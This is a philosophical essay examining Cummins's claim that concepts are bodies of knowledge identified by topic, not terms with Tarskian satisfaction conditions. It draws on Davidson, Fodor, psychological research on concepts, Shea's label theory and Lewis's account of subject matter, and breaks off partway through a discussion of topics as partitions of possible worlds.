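# Whether Learned Internal Representations Need Satisfaction Conditions or Are Identified by Topic

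## What satisfaction conditions are, and what the question asks

In the philosophy of language and mind, a satisfaction condition is what a thing must be like for a term, or a mental representation, to be true of it. The word 'horse' is true of a thing if and only if that thing is a horse. A whole sentence has a truth condition instead. 'Bess is a horse' is true if and only if Bess is a horse. A mental representation is an inner state or item that stands for something, and its content is what it represents, or how it represents things as being. Many philosophers want to explain content in terms that natural science could accept. Their standard view, according to Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), is that truth conditions are at least part of content.

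The philosopher Robert Cummins disagreed. According to Cummins (2002), in *Truth and Meaning*, a body of knowledge lets a person recognise horses, reason about them and understand the word 'horse', and people identify that knowledge by its topic, much as they identify a book. He took a concept to be such a body of knowledge, and his model for how a mind might store one was the artificial neural network, which keeps what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. A representation is learned when its owner acquires it through experience or training, as a network does when training adjusts those strengths, rather than having it from birth or being given it by a programmer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used 'learned' more strictly and did not apply it to concepts that experience merely causes, much as exposure causes a cold.

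### From 'brown' and 'horse' to a true sentence

The exact notion of satisfaction comes from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who in 1933 showed how to define 'true sentence' for several formal languages. His standard definitions begin with satisfaction and reach truth only at the end. Five clauses in his manner are enough for a scrap of English:

1. A thing satisfies 'brown' if and only if it is brown.
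2. A thing satisfies 'horse' if and only if it is a horse.
3. A thing satisfies an adjective followed by a noun if and only if it satisfies the adjective and it satisfies the noun.
4. 'Bess' refers to Bess.
5. A sentence of the form 'N is a P' is true if and only if the thing to which N refers satisfies P.

By clause 3, a thing satisfies 'brown horse' if and only if it satisfies 'brown' and satisfies 'horse'. By clauses 1 and 2, this means that the thing is brown and is a horse. The theory doesn't need a separate clause for 'brown horse', since its condition follows from the conditions of the two words and the way they combine. By clause 5, 'Bess is a brown horse' is true if and only if the thing to which 'Bess' refers satisfies 'brown horse'. By clause 4, 'Bess' refers to Bess. So 'Bess is a brown horse' is true if and only if Bess is brown and Bess is a horse.

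Clause 3 follows the form of one of Tarski's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* states that an assignment of objects to variables satisfies 'F and G' if and only if it satisfies F and satisfies G. Tarski could not have started from truth, because the parts of a sentence often have no truth value. For example, 'For all x, x is brown' is false, but 'x is brown' is neither true nor false, because its variable is free. The word 'brown' has no truth value either. Tarski also proposed a test for definitions of truth, Convention T, which requires a good definition to imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

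Clause 3 does not hold for all adjectives. As the American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out, being a good actress is not the same as being good and being an actress. Treating 'good actress' as a single term would not help, since the theory would then need separate clauses for 'good mother', 'good companion to dogs' and so on without end. A more basic limit is that clause 2 uses the word 'horse' to give the condition for 'horse', so no one could learn from it what horses are. Satisfaction conditions do supply a standard of correctness. If someone takes a cow for a horse on a dark night, the obvious account of the mistake is that the cow does not satisfy the representation.

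### Davidson's Conjecture

In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) proposed using the kind of truth theory Tarski had built for formal languages to give the meanings of sentences in natural ones. He wanted to explain how a speaker who has mastered a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules can understand any of a potential infinity of sentences. He thought that assigning each word an entity as its meaning did not help explain this. For example, a single rule covers 'the father of Annette', 'the father of the father of Annette' and so on. It says that 'the father of', put in front of a term, yields a phrase that refers to the father of whomever the term refers to. The rule does not require 'the father of' itself to stand for anything. For whole sentences, Davidson wanted a theory that would match each sentence of the language with a statement of what it means. He replaced the words 'means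 that', which he found troublesome, with 'is true if and only if', and so arrived at Tarski's pattern. He concluded that giving the truth conditions of a sentence is a way of giving its meaning.

Cummins calls the resulting doctrine Davidson's Conjecture, and states it in three versions:

1. A theory of meaning for a language is a truth-conditional semantics for it, that is, a theory that derives truth conditions as the five clauses do.
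2. To know the meaning of an expression is to know a satisfaction condition for it.
3. Meanings are satisfaction conditions.

Cummins treats the three versions as interchangeable for most of his purposes, but they can't all be attributed to Davidson with equal confidence. The first is the thesis of the 1967 paper (which Cummins's chapter wrongly calls "Meaning and Truth"). The second is a claim about speakers' knowledge, which Cummins finds only in another of Davidson's essays. But the 1967 paper comes close to it, since Davidson wrote there that knowing what it is for any sentence of a language to be true amounts, "in one good sense", to understanding the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* also presents the truth theory as a model of a significant part of what a person knows in understanding a language. It is doubtful that Davidson held the third version.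 Cummins describes him as cagey about it and attributes it to his followers, and Davidson's objection to meanings as entities was that they had no demonstrated use.

The difference shows up in a case that Davidson raised against himself. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, since both halves are true, yet it hardly gives the meaning of 'Snow is white'. Davidson replied that we should test the theory as a whole. If a theory produced this statement but still used the structure of every sentence to match truths with truths and falsehoods with falsehoods, he thought that nothing essential to meaning would be missing. His reply defends the first version, but it gives little support to the claim that the meaning of a single sentence, taken alone, is whatever condition happens to match it in truth value.

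### How the Conjecture passed from language to mind

Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for believing, wanting, hoping or fearing that something is the case. The language of thought hypothesis is a theory of what these attitudes consist in. Medieval philosophers, chiefly William of Ockham, held early versions of it, and Fodor revived it in 1975. It holds that thinking takes place in an inner code, Mentalese, which has its own words and sentences. Cummins writes Mentalese terms between bars, so |horse| is the Mentalese word that refers to horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the central idea this way: a person believes that p if and only if there is a mental representation S such that S means that p and the person stands in a certain psychological relation to S. That relation depends on the role S plays. A person believes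 a sentence that serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action, and wants a sentence to be true when it sets a goal. Fodor took a concept to be a Mentalese word together with what it denotes.

Cummins reconstructs the argument from language to mind in three steps. The meaning of a linguistic expression is a satisfaction condition. To understand an expression that means M, a person must be able to form a mental representation that means M. Hence mental representations have satisfaction conditions. Suppose a groom hears 'Bess is a brown horse' and understands it. He must then be able to have a thought with the same content, and by the Conjecture that content is a truth condition. If he believes what he hears, his belief is a Mentalese sentence, |Bess is a brown horse|, that serves as a premise in his reasoning. The belief is true if and only if that sentence is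 true, and the sentence gets its truth condition from |Bess|, |brown| and |horse|, much as the English sentence gets its truth condition from its words.

Cummins recalls that before Davidson, philosophers mostly studied meaning as something people do with words. Paul Grice's followers explained what expressions mean by the propositional attitudes of the people who use them, which left the content of those attitudes unexplained. Fodor and Stephen Schiffer then treated an attitude as a mental representation playing a certain role. On that hypothesis, which Ryder says naturalistic theories of content almost universally adopt, the attitude inherits its content from the representation. Philosophers again took that content to be a truth condition, so a programme that began without truth-conditional semantics came to depend on it.

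The short argument depends on its middle premise, that understanding a word means having an inner item with the same satisfaction condition. Davidson's paper concerns sentences and the people who utter them, so the argument needs this separate premise to reach anything inside the head. One might reject it. Pietroski (2018), whose view *Fostering Liars* summarises, holds that a single word can give access to a family of concepts that are not all true of the same things. On his proposal, meanings are instructions for fetching and assembling concepts, and the Conjecture is untenable.

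Cummins makes a similar objection to the Conjecture. He starts from what he calls the Communicative Constraint, that the meaning of an expression in a natural language is whatever a person has to know to understand it. He then argues that the mental structures people use to understand language have no truth-conditional semantics. If so, the Conjecture is wrong about meaning in the sense that matters for communication. He allows that English might still have a truth-conditional semantics, but says there would be no good reason to expect one in a mature psychology of language.

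He also attributes to the other side a stronger conclusion than the three lines support, that mental representation is "classical", meaning built like a language out of arbitrary symbols. But a belief's truth condition does not by itself settle the format of the state that carries it. Theorists have long posited mental maps and images whose content depends on their parts and arrangement, although these seem to contain no words for 'not' or 'or'.

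### Three claims about the same conditions

Philosophers who call mental representation truth-conditional may mean any of three claims. The first is that mental representations have satisfaction conditions. The second is that these conditions individuate representations, meaning that they determine whether two representations count as the same. The third is that the conditions explain what the system does. The arguments for one claim do not carry over to the others.

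Suppose a stable keeps its computer records under codes, and H17 is the code for horses. The code has a satisfaction condition, because it is true of horses and of nothing else. But that condition does not individuate the code. The staff could reassign H17 to donkeys next year and it would still be the same code, and they could use a second, distinct code for horses in the feed accounts. Nor does the condition explain much of what the computer does. When a groom enters H17, instructions on hoof care come up because they are in the file the code leads to. If someone had put the wrong file there, the wrong instructions would come up, even though the staff still used H17 for horses. The staff gave the code its condition, and nobody does that for items in the head. What could fix satisfaction conditions there is a large question, but whatever the answer, it is one claim that an item has a satisfaction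 condition, another that the condition individuates the item, and a third that the condition explains what the system does.

A mental representation can also have a satisfaction condition without being identified by it. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus, so a Mentalese |Hesperus| and a Mentalese |Phosphorus| would be true of exactly the same thing. Yet a person can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and may act differently on the two thoughts. Explaining the difference requires two representations with the same satisfaction condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually all defenders of Mentalese now also hold that the Mentalese word for cats could have denoted something else if its causal links or its role in the mind had been different. On this view, the word has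 a satisfaction condition but does not have it essentially.

The opposite view also has defenders. Frances Egan calls a state essentially intentional if it would be a different type of state with a different content, or with none. In *How to think about mental content*, she writes that a crucial part of the received view of mental representation is the idea that cognitive science appeals to such states. Despite the apparent conflict, this idea may be compatible with the consensus about Mentalese words, because psychologists could classify a belief by its content and still allow that the inner symbol that carries it might have meant something else.

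Although Fodor favored satisfaction conditions, his view of computation gives a reason to doubt that they play any direct part in explanation. He held that mental computation responds to the form of symbols, not their meaning. A mind that infers |Bess is a horse| from |Bess is brown and Bess is a horse| detaches one half of a conjunction, and it would do the same if |horse| were true of donkeys. This view helps explain how a physical system can reason, but it also suggests that meaning explains nothing, a worry Fodor worked hard to allay. Critics answer that meaning plainly matters, since I walk to the grocery store partly because my intention concerns the grocery store and not the post office. Some hold that computation itself can be sensitive to meaning, for instance to the fact that a symbol means 'and' rather than 'or'.

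Cummins has a different reason for doubt, which would hold even if these critics were right. Someone sends you to milk the cow. You look in the barn, recognise her, and a |cow| occurs in your head. To recognise her, you had to know how cows look. The symbol is arbitrary, so it contains none of that knowledge and only signals that you have recognised her. Next you must find the udder, and |cow| helps only by calling up what you know about cows. Cummins grants, for the sake of argument, that the symbol has a satisfaction condition, but he thinks the stored knowledge explains how you manage to milk the cow.

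A defender of Mentalese can reply that the knowledge itself consists of sentences, such as |cows have udders between their back legs|, to which the term |cow| contributes. Cummins anticipates this reply and answers that the explanation then rests on a whole set of sentences that amounts to a theory of cows, and no longer on the term that cows satisfy. That seems right about the term alone. It does not yet show that truth conditions explain nothing, because each sentence in the set would have them, and a person whose sentences about udders were false would have trouble milking a cow.

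## Cummins's view that a concept is a body of knowledge identified by its topic

If the term |cow| contributes so little to milking a cow, the stored knowledge looks like the better candidate for the concept. Cummins reaches that view by asking what it takes to understand a word. He defines an expression's communicative meaning as whatever a person must have in the head to understand it, and he asks whether communicative meanings are satisfaction conditions. Communicative meaning covers only what a working mind still needs to understand a particular expression. It excludes what understanding any word requires, such as being awake and, as he says in a note, "smarter than a post".

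His argument that communicative meanings are not satisfaction conditions has roughly this form:

1. By the Communicative Constraint, the meaning of an expression is whatever a person has to know to understand it.
2. To understand 'elevator', a person needs a more or less adequate concept of an elevator, and having one takes some basic knowledge of elevators.
3. People identify such knowledge by its topic, as they identify a book. A book about horses has horses as its topic, but it does not refer to them.
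4. A satisfaction condition belongs to something that can be true of things, as 'horse' is true of Bess. A body of knowledge about horses is not true of Bess in this way, and neither is a book about horses.
5. So communicative meanings are not satisfaction conditions.

Cummins does not state premise 4 separately, but the step from 3 to 5 needs it.

### The elevator and the book

When asked what 'elevator' means, people usually say what an elevator is. Cummins imagines a fairly articulate speaker who describes a little room like a closet that moves up and down a shaft in a building, adds that it beats taking the stairs, says she thinks it works by pulleys, mentions the buttons, and draws a diagram. Cummins thinks this would be plenty, in ordinary life or in a psychology experiment, to show that she has the concept, and that she knows what the word means. Because the same knowledge is enough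 for both, he takes the concept and the communicative meaning to be the same thing.

A defender of Davidson's Conjecture could reply that a little room that moves up and down a shaft is roughly what a thing must be for 'elevator' to be true of it. So the speaker may have shown that she knows a satisfaction condition, as the second version of the Conjecture requires. But much of what she said is not part of that condition. A very slow elevator is still an elevator, and so is one that a hydraulic piston pushes up from below without pulleys. She could be wrong about the pulleys and still understand the word. Her knowledge therefore goes beyond the condition in some places and conflicts with it in others. Some core of that knowledge, perhaps the room and the shaft, may still be a satisfaction condition, and that core alone may explain her understanding of the word. Whether it does depends on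 how people store what they know, which psychologists have studied.

Premise 3 rests on the comparison with books. What a person knows about elevators is also knowledge of buildings and pulleys, just as a book about elevators would have to discuss both, but the topic is still elevators. Cummins sums up his view, "with some trepidation", by saying that a concept is a theory, since people identify theories and concepts in the same way. There are theories of motion, pain and success, and there are concepts of each. He isn't sure what a theory would refer to. If a theory were a set of sentences, which he denies, it might refer to the proposition that the sentences jointly express, but a theory of horses still would not refer to horses.

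Cummins also argues from how we use concepts in understanding, recognition and reasoning. Suppose someone warns you not to ride the brown horse because he is likely to gallop. The warning is useless unless your understanding of 'horse' is connected to your ability to tell horses from other things people ride. Without that connection, you might avoid the wrong thing, such as an elevator. One body of knowledge about horses would serve all three purposes.

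### Milking the cow, step by step

According to Cummins, an arbitrary mental symbol can help explain what someone does in only three ways. It can trigger a procedure, cue stored knowledge, or be a constituent of a more complex representation. His example of the cow in the barn shows how much the first two can explain. The table lists his steps, and its first row spells out the division of labour that he leaves implicit.

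| Step | What the Mentalese term for cows does | What stored knowledge does |
|---|---|---|
| You plan to find the cow and decide to look in the barn | Appears in the statement of the goal | Includes where people keep cows |
| You look into a stall and recognise her | Occurs once you have recognised her, and so signals the result | Includes how cows look and, tacitly, the patterns they tend to cast on the retina |
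| You move on to the next part of the plan | Triggers it | Nothing further yet |
| You look for the udder | Cues what you know about cows | Includes where the udder is, perhaps in an image of a cow |

The term has a function in every row, and a plan without such signals might stall. But any other arbitrary mark with the same connections would have triggered the same step and cued the same knowledge. The third role, as a constituent, matters if the knowledge itself consists of Mentalese sentences about cows, which Cummins calls an internal tacit theory. He suspects that many defenders of Mentalese already believe that stored knowledge provides the explanation, which he considers a large concession.

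Cummins concludes that no psychological structure could be both a concept and a term of the kind to which Tarski's clauses apply. Having the term |fish| wouldn't help someone who knew nothing about fish to recognise them, and your understanding of the word 'fish' is, he says, exactly as good as your concept FISH. For example, a marine biologist understands 'fish' better than a four-year-old does. A difference in knowledge can explain this, but the word's satisfaction condition can't if it is the same for both of them.

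If words mainly cue knowledge, a listener may end up with something that shares no meaning with the words that produced it. Cummins illustrates this with a set of numbered bins that hold model houses, trees, ponds and street lights, and a table marked with a grid. By following instructions to put an item from a certain bin on a certain square, you build a model village, although the instructions cannot refer to a house or a pond. The example counts against the middle premise of the argument from language to mind, that understanding an expression requires forming a mental representation with the same meaning. But it shows only that communication could work without shared meanings. Cummins thinks it very likely that natural language does work this way. English, however, has words that are true of houses and ponds, which the bin instructions lack, so his case for English rests on the examples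 of the elevator and the cow.

### Two limits, and a later distinction

Cummins calls identification by topic a heuristic that points you in the right direction if you want to look something up, "but not much more". He has no general analysis of what determines the topic of a book or a body of knowledge. People know different things about horses, each person's knowledge keeps changing, and which parts of it come to mind depends on the cues and on what was already active. He still expects people's core knowledge to overlap a great deal. On his view, then, whether two people have the same concept of a horse is a rough matter of degree. Satisfaction conditions would give a sharper answer, since two terms are either true of the same things or not.

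Cummins says that his argument does not refute Davidson's Conjecture, and it leaves open whether English has a truth-conditional semantics. It only removes most of the Conjecture's relevance to cognitive science. This is more cautious than the numbered argument, which would make the third version of the Conjecture false if premise 1 gave the only sense of 'meaning'. Cummins evidently wants to avoid a dispute about the word 'meaning'. He also allows that artificial languages may exist primarily to express truths, and that any use they have in communication may depend on their connections with natural languages.

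In later work with a co-author, Cummins distinguished 'meaning' from 'content'. He used 'meaning' for what words and utterances mean and what people mean by them, which cognitive science has to explain. He used 'content' for a property of mental representations and of signals that indicate something, which cognitive science uses to explain things. He held that it is a mistake to identify the two, and that recognizing this raises a serious problem about how the contents cognitive science is likely to supply could give rise to meanings. Given this distinction, 'elevator' could mean what Davidson's followers say it means, while the states that explain a speaker's grasp of it have contents of some other kind.

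### What psychologists have found in the store

The suggestion that the elevator speech has a satisfaction condition at its core would be right if people stored definitions. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, call this view the classical theory. On that theory, the concept BACHELOR might consist of representations for being unmarried, being male and being an adult. Anything that meets all three conditions is a bachelor, and a person can recognize bachelors by checking for them. The same structure would then guide recognition and determine what the concept is true of, and Cummins's contrast between a body of knowledge and a satisfaction condition would be much weaker.

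Evidence about how people categorise counted against the view that concepts are definitions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people categorise by prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin does not fly, as birds typically do, but it has enough of the typical properties to count as a bird. People categorise such atypical members more slowly and less accurately, a finding that has proved robust. Definitions alone give no reason to expect this, because a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does. A rival account holds that people store a few examples, or exemplars, such as one metal spoon and one wooden one, and compare new things with those.

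Neither account easily explains Frank Keil's finding that children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat. If they were going by appearances, they should have called it a cat. Results like this support the "theory theory" of Gregory Murphy, Douglas Medin and Susan Carey, on which people categorise and reason with theoretical knowledge, including beliefs about causes and hidden essences. Carey gives a different sort of example in her work on numbers, where she holds that a child properly grasps division only on understanding that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never brings it to zero.

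Cummins uses 'theory' more broadly than they do. He notes that psychologists disagree about how people store and use what they know about a kind of thing, but agree that a concept is stored knowledge that lets people recognise and reason about it. An organised set of remembered spoons would count as a concept of spoons. Cummins doesn't have to choose between the psychologists' accounts, and he cites what they share as support for his view. He adds that nobody in the psychological literature takes concepts to be Mentalese terms. He may overstate how settled the usage is, since The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines concepts as recombinable elements of conscious thought that refer to things in the world, and reports that, on one prominent view, they behave like words.

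Most researchers now accept that prototypes, exemplars and theories all play a part, sometimes for the same subject matter. Edouard Machery concluded from this in 2009 that there are no concepts, since the word does not pick out a single kind of thing that psychology could study. Daniel Weiskopf said instead that each structure is a different concept. Contrary to Machery, Khalidi (2023) argues in *Concepts* that 'concept' does name a real cognitive kind, and that the empirical work addresses different levels of explanation.

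If Machery is right, the negative half of Cummins's view survives, since none of the structures is a term that dogs satisfy, but the positive half is harder to defend. Suppose someone has memories of particular dogs, a summary of the typical dog and some beliefs about canine biology. All of this is about dogs, so by Cummins's test it is one concept. But its parts work differently. To predict how quickly the person will recognise an unfamiliar breed, a psychologist needs to know which part the person will use, and the topic doesn't determine that.

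### Are psychologists and philosophers talking about the same thing?

Perhaps Cummins and Fodor don't really conflict, because they use 'concept' for different things. Martin Roth, commenting on the blog post *Two Kinds of Concept*, wrote that people who work on concepts often talk at cross-purposes, and that their purposes often differ by discipline, with philosophers more interested in semantic issues. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2007) opens with a similar complaint from the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1892 that the sense of 'concept' is sometimes psychological, sometimes logical, and sometimes perhaps a confused mixture.

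According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists ask which structures and processes are responsible for how people use concepts, while philosophers ask what a concept refers to, and so what it contributes to the truth conditions of thoughts. The phrase "pick out" can mean either categorising things or referring to them. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles will use her concept to pick out the wrong ailments when she makes a diagnosis, but the concept still refers to arthritis. If the questions are this different, evidence about how people categorise can't refute a claim about reference.

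Anyone who defends satisfaction conditions in this way grants that people recognise arthritis, reason about it and follow talk about it by using a body of information, some of which may be false. They also grant that this information doesn't settle in any straightforward way what the concept refers to. They can still hold that mental representations have satisfaction conditions, but they can no longer expect those conditions by themselves to explain how people understand words, which the conditions were meant to do in the argument from language to mind. Defenders of that argument still disagree with Cummins, but if they reply in this way, they accept most of his view of what understanding takes.

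The disagreement is a substantial one about the mind, as well as about the word 'concept'. The encyclopedia reserves 'concept' for the mental representation and, following Ruth Millikan, uses 'conception' for the information that goes with it. In these terms, Cummins's thesis is that understanding a word requires a conception, and that a concept without one is useless for understanding it. Laurence and Margolis use the phrase "little more than a terminological debate" for a different dispute, over whether 'concept' should name mental representations or Frege's senses, which are abstract ways of presenting a thing. They say a theory can include both, with senses helping to determine which representations count as the same. In Cummins's dispute, however, the Mentalese term and the body of knowledge are both supposed to be in the head, and naming them doesn't settle which one explains what people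 can do.

### A label with knowledge attached

A mind might need both a term such as |cow| and a body of knowledge about cows. Laurence and Margolis had already proposed that concepts are atomic representations, which have no internal structure, linked to several types of conceptual structure. They also distinguish two ways a concept can have structure. It may contain other concepts as parts, as DROPPED THE ACCORDION contains ACCORDION, so that nobody can think the first without the second. Or it may just dispose its owner to make certain inferences. A person can think RED without thinking COLOR, provided that she is disposed to infer that a red thing is coloured. If knowledge about cows is attached to |cow| in this second way, a person can use the term in thought without using most of the knowledge.

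Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) develops this idea in detail. (Shea also wrote the encyclopedia entry on concepts, so the two are not independent sources.) He takes a concept to be a label held in working memory, the small store of items in active use. A thinker can combine the label freely with others and use it to access a body of information about its subject. That body is at least as varied as a theory in Cummins's sense. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it ranges from spatial maps to stored beliefs and includes prototypes and what psychologists call theories.

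Much of the information isn't in sentences. In one experiment that Shea describes, people had to predict when water would spill from various glasses as someone tipped them. Those who only reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. They could use their knowledge of how water behaves when they imagined the tipping, but apparently not as a premise in reasoning. This supports Cummins on one point, that the knowledge people rely on need not consist of Mentalese sentences.

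Shea uses an example from computing to explain what the label adds. A university's timetabling program might contain a pointer, which is the address of a place in memory, to the number of students registered for a seminar. The program can use the pointer to set up a calculation, such as dividing by 15 and rounding up to get the number of groups, and fetch the number only when it needs an output. Similarly, a thinker can reason with labels without using the information about their subjects. From "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is a human", she can infer that Socrates is mortal without using anything else she knows about him. Someone in the barn who knows that every cow there needs milking, and that this animal is one of them, can infer that it needs milking even if he doesn't know where the udder is. Cummins's example is mostly about recognising and handling a cow, and involves little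 inference of this kind.

A single label can also lead to different information on different occasions. Shea cites Jake Quilty-Dunn's account of how people understand 'the school burnt down', in which the rest of the sentence makes SCHOOL bring up what they know about schools as buildings but not as institutions. If the concept were simply all that knowledge, we would still need to explain what stays the same when a thinker uses one part of it at one time and another part later.

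Shea makes a large concession to Cummins. Within a single episode of thinking, two occurrences count as the same concept if the mind processes them in the same way because of their physical form. But the form of a label is arbitrary, and the same form might later label a different subject. Across episodes, therefore, occurrences belong to the same concept, for a given thinker, when they label the same body of information. So even on a theory that keeps terms, stored knowledge individuates the concept over time, much as Cummins proposes, and satisfaction conditions play no part.

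Cummins had already granted that, if there are Mentalese terms, they cue the corresponding theories. To accept the label theory, he would also have to grant that terms let people combine and reason with what they are not currently thinking about in any detail. He could do so without giving up the claim that understanding 'fish' takes knowledge of fish. His claim that one structure can't both combine with other symbols and contain knowledge is less secure. It assumes that a mental term is arbitrary and so contains no information about what it stands for. In a model by Chris Eliasmith that Shea discusses, the items that combine are compressed versions of perceptual representations. They keep some of the structure of the originals, and the system can expand them into approximate copies. Such a symbol for cows would keep some information about how cows look and could still be part of larger structures.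 Shea does not require labels to be like this, and he uses the model to illustrate how working memory might operate, not as an established account of it. But the model does show that combining and containing knowledge are not incompatible by definition.

The label's satisfaction condition seems to explain little in the inference about Socrates, since the same step would be valid whoever 'Socrates' named. But Shea points to another kind of inference. Someone who thinks that Fido is a dog may go straight to the thought that Fido barks, without using a general premise about dogs. This step is a good one only because the first concept refers to dogs, the second refers to barking, and dogs do bark. A child who learns that dogs bark may practise the step until it is automatic, and on Shea's account she acquires the habit because of what her concepts mean. Similarly, in the barn, what your knowledge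 is true of may help explain why the milking succeeds, even though the symbol that cued that knowledge was arbitrary. Shea sets aside the question of what makes a concept refer to dogs or cows until there is a detailed account of how conceptual thinking works.

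## What makes a body of knowledge about one topic and not another

Cummins leaves open what determines the topic of a body of knowledge, a question much like the one Shea sets aside, and he doubts that the notion of a topic is very precise. He compares bodies of knowledge to books, and a book is about horses at least partly because the word 'horse' appears throughout it and is true of horses. If a body of knowledge is about horses for the same sort of reason, because it has parts that refer to horses, then topics depend on satisfaction conditions and Cummins has not found an alternative to them. If it has no such parts, something else must make it about horses, and he does not say what.

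If Cummins accepted that topics depend on reference, he would give up less than it seems. His argument that a concept is not a term would survive, because a topic could depend on what the parts of a theory refer to even though the whole theory is not true of Bess or any other horse. But reference alone would not settle the topic. A riding manual may mention the rider more often than the horse. Cummins would also struggle to appeal to the reference of parts, since he doesn't take a theory to be a set of sentences and says that nobody knows how to read a network's connection strengths, so he needs something other than reference to fix the topic.

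### Source, file, use and fit

A body of knowledge may be about its dominant source. According to the encyclopedia entry *Evans, Gareth (1946–1980)*, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the body of information that speakers associate with it. He was responding, in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), to Saul Kripke's suggestion that a name gets its reference in an initial baptism and that later speakers take it over from earlier ones. Evans objected that a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. 'Madagascar' once named part of the African mainland, until Europeans, including Marco Polo, misunderstood what they had heard and used it for the island. Nearly everything people now associate with the name comes from the island, so on Evans's account it now refers to the island.

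Evans was writing about names of particular things, but his proposal extends easily to Cummins's bodies of knowledge. A person's knowledge would be about horses if most of it came from horses. No part of it would have to refer to anything, and it could contain many mistakes, since a false rumour that began with Bess is still about Bess.

Yang (2017) argues in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* that the proposal gives unintuitive results when the causal source is the wrong one and when it faces what philosophers call the qua-problem. For example, a city child might learn everything she knows about horses from an illustrator who used donkeys as models. Most people would say that she has some false beliefs about horses, not that she knows a lot about donkeys. The qua-problem for horses is that every horse is also a mammal. Whenever a horse supplies information, a mammal does too, so the source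 does not determine whether the resulting knowledge is about horses or mammals.

François Recanati's *Mental Files* (2012) gives a larger role to the relation between thinker and thing. A mental file stores information about a single thing, and it depends on a relation through which the thinker can learn about that thing, such as seeing it or hearing about it. Suppose you watch a distant animal and record in your file that it is a brown horse with a limp. If the animal is a donkey, your file is still about the donkey, because that is what you are watching. Neither the amount of information in the file nor its truth determines what the file is about. But Recanati was mainly concerned with thoughts about particular things, and his files refer to those things, whereas Cummins says that a concept has a topic and no referent.

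The topic of a body of knowledge might also depend on what people apply it to. Someone who looks for an udder on a cow is applying what he knows about cows to a cow. But someone who mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night applies what he knows about horses to a cow, and that doesn't make his knowledge of horses partly about cows. To exclude such cases, we would have to say what the knowledge is for, as functional theories of reference try to do for mental terms.

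The remaining possibility is that a body of knowledge is about whatever it fits best. This requires an account of fit. If the knowledge consists of sentences, it fits horses to the extent that horses satisfy its predicates, so topics again depend on satisfaction conditions. If the knowledge is more like a picture or a map, fit may be a matter of accuracy rather than truth. Even then, fit can pick out the wrong thing. A careless plan of one barn may match another barn in the next county, but it is still a bad plan of the first barn rather than a good plan of the second.

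These candidates can give different answers in a single case. A new groom hears on his first day about a mare called Bess. For months he watches another mare, Nell, from a distance and takes her for Bess. He misjudges much of what he sees, and by chance his beliefs best fit Dolly, a mare in the next village whom he has never met. Today he relies on all these beliefs to saddle Bess. His information comes mainly from Nell, he is using it on Bess, and it best fits Dolly. On Recanati's account, he probably has two files, one from hearing about Bess and one from watching Nell, which he has wrongly linked. Dolly seems to be the wrong answer because nothing connects the groom with her, so fit alone can't determine the topic. Choosing between Bess and Nell is much harder. This somewhat supports Cummins's suspicion that topic is a loose notion, but it also means that a topic won't always settle which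 concept someone has.

### Topics as divisions of possible worlds

Logicians have worked out more exact theories of topic, which they usually call subject matter. David Lewis gave one of the earliest and simplest in two papers of 1988. He started from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In *Relevant implication*, he noted that two worlds are exactly alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries are exact duplicates or if neither has one. Any subject matter sorts the worlds in this way into cells, where worlds in the same cell are alike in that respect. Lewis identified the subject matter with this division, which mathematicians call a partition. Plebani and Spolaore (2021) explain in *Subject Matter* that the number of stars is also a subject matter, though it does not correspond to a part of the world. One cell contains the worlds with no stars, the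 next those with exactly one, and so on. They add that we can also think of a subject matter as a question, here "How many stars are there?", with one cell for each complete answer.

Suppose that worlds can differ only in whether a certain horse is brown, whether it is lame, and whether a certain barn is red. There are then eight worlds.

| World | Is the horse brown? | Is the horse lame? | Is the barn red? | Cell of the topic "the horse" |
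|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | A |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | B |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | B |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | C |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | C |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | D |
| 8 | No | No | No | D |

Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in the barn, so they are alike with respect to the horse and share a cell. The topic "the horse" therefore has four cells. For Lewis, a sentence is entirely about a topic if its truth value is the same throughout each cell. *Some Aspects of Modality in Analytical Mechanics* equivalently requires the worlds where the sentence is true to form a union of cells. 'The horse is brown' is true in worlds 1 to 4 (cells A and B), and 'The horse is not brown' is true in worlds 5 to 8 (cells C and D). So both sentences are entirely about the horse, although their truth conditions are opposite.

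'The barn is red' fails the test because it is true in one world from each cell. In this example, someone who knew everything about the horse would still know nothing about the barn. The eight worlds form 256 sets, counting the empty set and the set of all eight. Only 16 of these are unions of the four cells, and so entirely about the horse.

A sentence can pass this test for more than one topic. 'The horse is brown' is also entirely about the horse's colour, whose two cells are worlds 1 to 4 and worlds 5 to 8, and entirely about everything there is, which has one world per cell. It passes for any partition that never puts a world where the horse is brown in the same cell as one where it isn't, and with eight worlds there are 225 such partitions.

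Plebani and Spolaore choose among them by asking which question a sentence answers, using the speaker's emphasis as a guide. With the stress on 'brown', 'the horse is brown' answers "What is the horse like?", and its topic is the horse. With the stress on 'horse', it answers "What is brown?", and its topic is the things that are brown. Plebani and Spolaore also stipulate that a sentence and its negation have the same topic, so 'the horse is brown' and 'the horse is not brown', both with the stress on 'brown', share the topic "the horse" in the table.

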